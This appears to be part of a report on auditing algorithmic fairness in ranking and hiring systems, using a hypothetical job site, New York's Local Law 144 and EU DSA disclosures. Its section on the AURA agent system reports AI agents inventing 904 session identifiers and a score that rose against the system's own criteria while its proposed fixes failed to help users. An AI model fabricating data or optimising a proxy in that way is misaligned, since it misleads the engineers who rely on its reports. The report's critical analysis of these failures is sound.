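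The envy-freeness audit by Do and colleagues is also sequential. They assume that the recommender doesn't change during the audit, which they consider reasonable if significant changes take weeks. Ferrywork should restart its test after each monthly retraining. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5% for the whole year, it would have to raise the threshold from 20 to 240, and the test would then need about 270 postings.

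### How much data a small group needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in a rate, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs roughly this many people before the change and the same number after it:

People needed = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. Suppose recruiters contact 20% of mothers in a typical month. Detecting a fall to 15% would require about 920 mothers in each period. If Ferrywork's survey of 5,000 job seekers included 600 mothers of small children, the smallest fall it could reliably detect would be about six points, from 20% to 14%. Detecting a change half as large requires about four times as many people. Checking whether mothers had fallen behind fathers would require about twice as many mothers, plus an equal number of fathers, because the fathers' rate is uncertain too.

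A weekly chart for mothers would therefore show mostly noise. Ferrywork would do better to compare them every six months, combine the results of several rounds, and look into individual complaints in the meantime.

### What should follow an alert

Deadlines would help engineers treat an unfair ranking as urgently as an outage:

1. The software sends the alert to the engineer on duty and to the in-house auditor.
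2. Within a working day, the engineer checks for faulty data, such as missing labels.
3. If the data is sound and the ratio is clearly below 0.8, Ferrywork goes back to the last model that passed.
4. Within a week, the engineers find the step where the gap arises.
5. The auditor decides when to close the alert and records the reason, even for a false alarm.

Going back to an old model protects job seekers from a faulty new one while the engineers investigate, but it won't help if the cause is a new filter or a change in the postings. The auditor should also review how many alerts were false, because staff will start to ignore alerts if most are false.

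### AI agents that read the logs

Someone still has to work out why a gap has appeared, and few teams have time to read thousands of lists. AI agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps, can do some of this work. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes a system that Disney ran on about 200,000 sessions from two streaming platforms. A cheap model judged whether each session's recommendations suited the user. Other agents sorted the bad sessions into categories, read the recommender's code, suggested causes and wrote changes for engineers to review. The run cost $349 on one platform and $253 on the other.

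The safeguards are sensible. The agents can read production data but not alter it, they edit only a copy of the code, and a named engineer is responsible for every change that goes live.

The results are less certain. The most common fault on both platforms was recommending the wrong genre. The agents proposed two fixes for it on one platform, but neither improved the ranking for the affected sessions in tests on stored data. In an early run, the agents also invented 904 session identifiers, and the software now removes any that don't appear in the data. In samples of about 200 sessions per platform, at least two of three language models agreed with 96% of the verdicts on one platform and 88% on the other, but people have yet to audit the diagnoses.

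The system has two further weaknesses in checking fairness. First, it rates a fault's severity by how common the fault is. On one platform, suggestions unsuitable for a user's age counted as "low" because they affected only 76 sessions, though a special rule kept them in the report. At Ferrywork, the same approach would put harm to a small group last. Second, the system judges sessions one at a time, which can't reveal a disparity between groups. A woman's list with one management posting may look reasonable until someone compares thousands of women's lists with men's.

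Agents are therefore more useful for explaining a gap than for finding one. After an alert, Ferrywork's auditor could give the agents the code and two sets of lists, without saying which group each set belongs to, and ask what might cause the difference. An engineer would then test each explanation.

### When the measure becomes a target

Once a team has to keep a metric above a limit, the metric can improve while the underlying problem remains. Akpinar and colleagues reran their simulation with a rule that gave both groups equal exposure per member. The majority, 65% of members, got 66.3% of the exposure, so the rule seemed to work. But the majority's lead in connections kept growing, though more slowly, because its members asked for suggestions more often and were more likely to connect. The exposure measure did not capture this gap, even though nobody had gamed it.

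In their work on AURA, Kim and colleagues repeatedly adjusted their system against 25 quality criteria, and its score on one platform rose from 17 to 24. Yet the two fixes that failed to improve the ranking were both for that platform. The criteria covered things like whether a proposed change was feasible and addressed the suspected cause, but not whether it helped users.

Ferrywork should therefore track interviews as well as exposure, and shouldn't tie engineers' bonuses to the weekly ratio. The auditor could also choose a second measure that the product team doesn't see, such as women's share of the top three places, record it with the board in advance, and disclose it after each quarterly audit. If the exposure ratio rose from 0.79 to 0.81 while women's share of the top three places fell, the auditor would have good reason to ask how the team had met its target.

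## Reporting findings and fixes to the people concerned

Ferrywork's auditor now has ratios, confidence intervals and a list of alerts, but few of the people affected by the rankings could use them in that form. An engineer needs to know which step of the software to change. A job seeker wants to know whether the site is keeping good postings from her, and what she can do about it.

### What each audience needs

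| Audience | What they need | Form | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | The step where the gap arises, sample lists, and the test a fix must pass | A ticket in the system they use for other faults | Weekly figures, and a ticket for every alert |
| Executives | Gaps beyond the limit, overdue fixes, and decisions that only they can make | Two pages, discussed at a meeting | Every three months, or at once for serious harm |
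| Regulators | The full method and results, and evidence that fixes worked | The complete report, with data they can recalculate | Every year, or as the law requires |
| Providers | How the ranking treats groups like theirs, and how to contest a result | A page in their account | After each full audit, and when the ranking rules change |
| Users | What the list is designed to predict, known gaps, and their options | A few sentences beside the list | Always available, with new figures after each full audit |
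| Researchers and campaigners | Definitions, group sizes, all results and earlier reports | A public archive with data files | After each full audit |

All the versions should give the same figures for the same dates. Staff can help choose the main figures, as Kiva's employees did when they designed indicators together. Since Ferrywork's job seekers are both users and providers, one page could serve them in both roles. For the daily list, it might read: "We rank postings by your estimated chance of an interview. In March, women saw 11 management postings per 100 and men saw 12. We have not compared ethnic groups. You can ask to see more management jobs here."

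### What a complete report contains

The full report needs eight parts:

1. Scope and omissions: the lists, groups and months the audit covered, and what it left out. If Ferrywork didn't mention that it had never compared ethnic groups, readers might assume that it had found no problem.
2. The auditor: who did the work, who chose and paid them, what other business they have with the company, and what data they saw.
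3. Measures: the formulas, position weights, baselines and limits, with the date when the company fixed them and any later changes.
4. Data: its source and period, how the auditor labelled groups, and how many people had no label.
5. Results: each group's size and own figure, the ratio, the confidence interval and the number of tests, including tests that found nothing.
6. Findings: which results failed, how serious the harm is, and what probably caused it.
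7. Response: an owner, a fix and a deadline for each finding, or the company's written reasons for rejecting it.
8. Follow-up: what happened to every finding from earlier rounds.

The owner of a finding should be someone who can change the system. If Ferrywork gave every finding to its fairness team, the product teams could keep treating the fixes as advice. Meßmer and Degeling add that a report should let others reproduce the audit and compare it with earlier audits and audits of other platforms. For Ferrywork, that would mean numbering each version of its ranking model and publishing the code that calculates the ratios.

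### A running record of issues

Between full reports, Ferrywork can keep a record with one row per finding. At the end of September, it might look like this:

| Issue | Found | Owner | Fix and deadline | Follow-up | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women see 8 management postings per 100 and men see 12 (ratio 0.67) | January | Head of the daily list | Rank by predicted interviews, by 1 March | March: 11 and 12 (0.92) | Fixed; weekly checks continue |
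| Mothers appear in 10 of every 100 searches and fathers in 14 (0.71) | January | Head of recruiters' search | Stop the job-title route from ranking career breaks low, by 1 June | July: 10 and 14 (0.71) | Fix failed; change the similar-profiles route too, by 1 November |
| Recruiters contact 12 of 40 older job seekers and 20 of 40 younger ones (0.60) | September | In-house auditor | Check 400 people in each group, by 15 December | None yet | Open; the gap could be due to chance |

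The engineers met their June deadline for mothers, and Ferrywork would have closed the issue if it had tracked only finished work. It should call an issue fixed only after a new measurement confirms the fix. It should also keep the failed attempt in the record, because the failure showed that the second retrieval route was supplying mostly the same people as the first.

### What continuous reporting adds, and where it misleads

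Yearly audits held each March would miss a gap that opened in April and closed in August, even though thousands of people might have looked for work during those months. A running record would show the gap and how long Ferrywork took to close it. It would also reveal a missed deadline within days instead of at the next audit.

Publishing figures frequently can mislead readers, though. The latest interview figures will always be incomplete, so they may show a decline that disappears when later data arrives. Ferrywork could label them as incomplete or wait two months before publishing them. Readers would also soon stop paying attention to a public page that turned red for every false alarm.

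A company can also make a record look better than the system it describes. If it closes nine trivial issues and leaves a serious one open, its completion rate is 90%, and splitting an easy issue into five raises the rate further. Staff might erase a failure by quietly changing a definition and recalculating the old figures. To prevent this, Ferrywork can sort the issues by severity, keep the original entries and add dated corrections below them.

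### What New York City requires employers to post

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, so its experience is a useful test of whether disclosure works. *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from screening people with an automated tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and they have published a summary of the audit. The auditor must be independent, and applicants must receive notice of the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

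The auditor calculates a rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects applicants, this is the share it selects. For a tool that scores them, it is the share who score above the median of everyone in the data. Then:

Impact ratio = a group's rate ÷ the highest rate of any group

For scoring tools, a ratio based on the median can miss disparities among the highest scorers, which matter most to an employer who interviews only the top few. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above the median, but the ten highest scores belong to eight men and two women. The law's ratio is 1, but if only those ten people get interviews, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates would be 0.25.

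According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, the employer must post the ratios and rates on the jobs section of its website, along with the number of people in each group, the source of the data, and the dates of the audit and the tool's first use. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires auditors to count people whose group is unknown but lets them leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

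The law sets no maximum gap, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though other laws against discrimination would also apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also does not specify how auditors should interpret the evidence or explain technical results to the public.

### How few employers posted audits

In late 2023, 155 students acted as job seekers for *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). They searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both a report and a notice.

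Many of the other employers may have complied with the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other evidence, including human judgement. Employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether its use is covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where a report is missing and nobody outside the company can tell whether it broke the law or had nothing to report.

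Some evidence suggests that employers withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, possibly most, of the tools on the market would fail that test. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

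Withholding an audit can cost an employer less than disclosing it. The city can fine the employer up to $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, but a discrimination lawsuit that used the audit as evidence could cost much more.

### What the posted audits left out

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for longer and had found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, by November 2024. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier figure of nine in 386, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios.

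Missing group labels were a bigger problem than the ratios. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Suppose a tool selects 240 of 400 men (60%) and 200 of 400 women (50%), and another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. The reported ratio is 0.83. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them, the true ratio would be 0.67 (40% divided by 60%), and if it selected them all, the ratio would be 1. When Gerchick and colleagues made equally extreme assumptions about the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Dividing the unlabelled applicants among the groups in proportion to the labelled ones reduced this to 28%.

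About a sixth of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results couldn't show how the tool treats anyone. Reports for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses of tools made by HireVue. The rules allow employers to pool their data, but readers then can't tell how any one employer treats its applicants, and pooling can hide large gaps, as it did in the study of pymetrics.

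Gerchick and colleagues also found employers replacing last year's report with a new one at the same web address. They recommend a public archive run by the enforcing agency, a standard address on each employer's site, permanent copies of old reports and a format that software can read. The format should include the tool's version number and the period the data covers. A worked example of each formula would also help, because more than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which the law's definition makes impossible.

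### Enforcement so far

People can report a missing audit, summary or notice through DCWP's official page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. But job seekers rarely know that an employer uses a tool unless the employer tells them. In June 2025, the agency's commissioner at the time told the city council that it had received few complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She added that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first" approach.

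In December 2025, New York State's comptroller strongly criticised how New York City's AI hiring law had been enforced in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about automated hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. DCWP had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, whereas the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP had also failed to consult the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

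The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* still described enforcement as quiet but warned employers that this could change quickly.

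A change now looks more likely. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the agency has a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, more money, more staff and a new research division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. However, most of the recent initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, and Levine is interested in algorithms for personalised pricing as well as hiring.

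Unlike New York, Connecticut won't require bias audits, but a law it passed in 2026 will require employers to give notice of such tools from October 2027, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. Notices are cheaper than audits, but applicants learn from them only that a tool exists and what data it uses, not how it treats people like them.

### Whether disclosure changes companies

New York's reports can't show whether hiring became fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the successors appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report. Without version numbers, a better ratio could result from a better tool, different applicants or a more favorable sample.

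The clearest response was that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law, as Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fair the human reviewers are, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

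Other cases suggest that publishing results works better when someone has the power to act on them. Meta met its published targets for housing ads while a court supervised it. Dutch and French bodies also made public findings against its job ads, but neither could force a change.

Airbnb, a partial exception, published its booking gap voluntarily, and the gap narrowed. But a company that chooses to publish such a figure probably already intends to reduce it, so publication may not have caused the improvement. The best test would be an experiment in which some companies had to publish their audits and similar ones did not, but none of these cases is such an experiment.

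### What users can do with an explanation

New York's law relies on job seekers to read the audits and avoid unfair employers. Wright and colleagues found this unrealistic. The students in their study often failed to find a report after clicking through an average of 19 pages, and they confused audits with privacy notices and diversity statements. None of the reports contained enough information to help someone decide whether to apply.

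The figures may also not suit this audience. An impact ratio measures statistical parity, which no participants in Luo and colleagues' study chose. A group average also wouldn't tell the creators in Smith's focus groups why a particular post failed. Since many users may never have thought about fairness to providers, an explanation should probably start with what the system predicts and who competes for places in the list. It can then give the gap and the reader's options.

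These studies asked people about fairness but not about the wording of a notice, so Ferrywork should test its own notice. It could ask 20 job seekers to read the notice and say which group saw more management postings, what the site hadn't checked and how to change their list. If many answered wrongly, Ferrywork would need to rewrite the notice, even if it was accurate.

Disclosure can also do harm. Wright and colleagues cite research in which equal-opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers, and other research in which they encouraged people to reveal their background to employers who then discriminated against them. If recruiters on Ferrywork remained prejudiced, a notice with the words "we treat everyone fairly" could have the same effect. Reporting what the company measured is safer than giving a general assurance.

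### How reports under the Digital Services Act reach the public

The three-month deadline for publishing audits under the Digital Services Act also applies to the platforms' risk assessments. Platforms must give the European Commission their reasons for any redactions.

The delay can be long. The Commission received X's first risk assessment on 14 September 2023, and X published a redacted version on 27 November 2024, the last day the law allowed. By then the report was 14 months old, and X should already have completed its next one.

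A journalist had tried to get the report sooner, as the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025) describes. He asked the Commission for it on 26 September 2023. The Commission refused, citing the need to protect X's commercial interests and, later, its own investigation of X as well. Without assessing which passages were sensitive, it presumed that it could withhold the whole report, as EU institutions may do with files on mergers and state aid.

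The Commission argued that companies would cooperate less if it released what they sent, and that public reactions might interfere with the auditors' work. The journalist replied that an investigation made openness more urgent, because public bodies were deciding whether to stop using X.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, sided largely with the journalist. Merger files are normally closed to outsiders, but the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish these reports even during an investigation, so not everything in them can be sensitive. The law also lets platforms publish before the deadline, and several had done so before their audits were complete. In November 2025 the Ombudsman found maladministration and recommended that the Commission assess the report passage by passage, including the parts X had removed. The journalist considered those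 redactions excessive. The Commission says it checks platforms' redactions, but it hadn't shared its assessment of X's, so the Ombudsman couldn't review it. Her final decision is dated 7 May 2026, more than two and a half years after the journalist's first request.

Scott and Jahangir describe even the published reports as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their publication, Tech Policy Press, therefore built the DSA Reports Library in 2026. It connects an AI assistant to a searchable collection of risk assessments, audits and platforms' responses to their auditors. The assistant can cite the page each answer came from, which makes the answer easier to check.

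The tool matches exact words, so a search for "discrimination" would miss a passage about "unequal treatment". It can also misread tables and footnotes, where a fairness report would put its most important figures. Platforms could avoid both problems by publishing their results as data files with standard names for each measure.

### Reasons to withhold results

Companies give four main reasons for keeping audit results private, and each justifies withholding something different.

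The first is privacy. Suppose Ferrywork reports that recruiters rejected 20 of 100 applicants for a job, and 18 of the 97 who weren't disabled. Subtraction shows that they rejected two of the three disabled applicants, who may be easy to identify. Ferrywork could combine several jobs or audit rounds until the group is large enough. New York's 2% rule works less well because it depends on a group's share of the pool, not its size. In a pool of a million applicants, it lets an auditor leave out 20,000 people, and in practice most of the groups it removed from the reports were Indigenous. Requiring a minimum number of people in each reported group would protect privacy and lose less information.

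The risk of gaming is a good reason to keep some details of a ranking formula secret. If Ferrywork published the exact weight of every phrase in a posting, employers would fill their postings with the highest-weighted phrases. But an employer can't use the exposure ratio for older job seekers to move up a list, so the risk of gaming doesn't justify keeping the audit results secret.

Legal liability is a stronger reason, because New York employers can create evidence against themselves by complying. A law could protect companies from having a published disparity used against them while they fix it, but without a deadline, it would reward companies that publish a disparity and don't fix it. Connecticut takes a more modest approach and lets its courts consider a company's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim.

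Trade secrets can justify withholding code, training data and the list of inputs from competitors, but not from a regulator or an auditor who has a duty of confidentiality. They rarely justify withholding the size of a gap between women and men.

### Audit-washing and tiered disclosure

If companies can withhold any audit results they like, the public record will make them look fairer than they are. Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited and half the tools fail. If all 50 employers with a passing tool publish the result but only ten of the others do, readers will see a pass rate of 83% instead of 50%, even if every published report is honest.

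Meßmer and Degeling warned in 2023 that vague rules on DSA audits could encourage audit-washing, in which platforms use audits to legitimise what they already do. New York's reports show how this can happen without false figures. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of "any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another report marked every result green although it contained only test data. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" although most applicants had no recorded race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone.

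Tiered disclosure is a compromise in which different readers get different amounts of detail:

- The public gets the scope, methods, group sizes, ratios, confidence intervals and record of issues.
- Approved researchers can also analyse data on individuals in a secure system, without taking copies.
- Regulators and the outside auditor can see everything, including code and internal messages about the findings.

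A company might move anything embarrassing to a restricted tier, but three rules would make this harder. The company should list what it has withheld from the public, with a reason and a date for reviewing the decision. Someone who has seen the full report, and whom the company can't dismiss for disagreeing, should confirm that the public version isn't misleading. And the company should never be allowed to hide that a finding exists, its size or the result of the fix. Under these rules, Ferrywork could withhold the formula for matching similar profiles, but it would have to tell job seekers that mothers still appeared in 10 of every 100 searches and fathers in 14.
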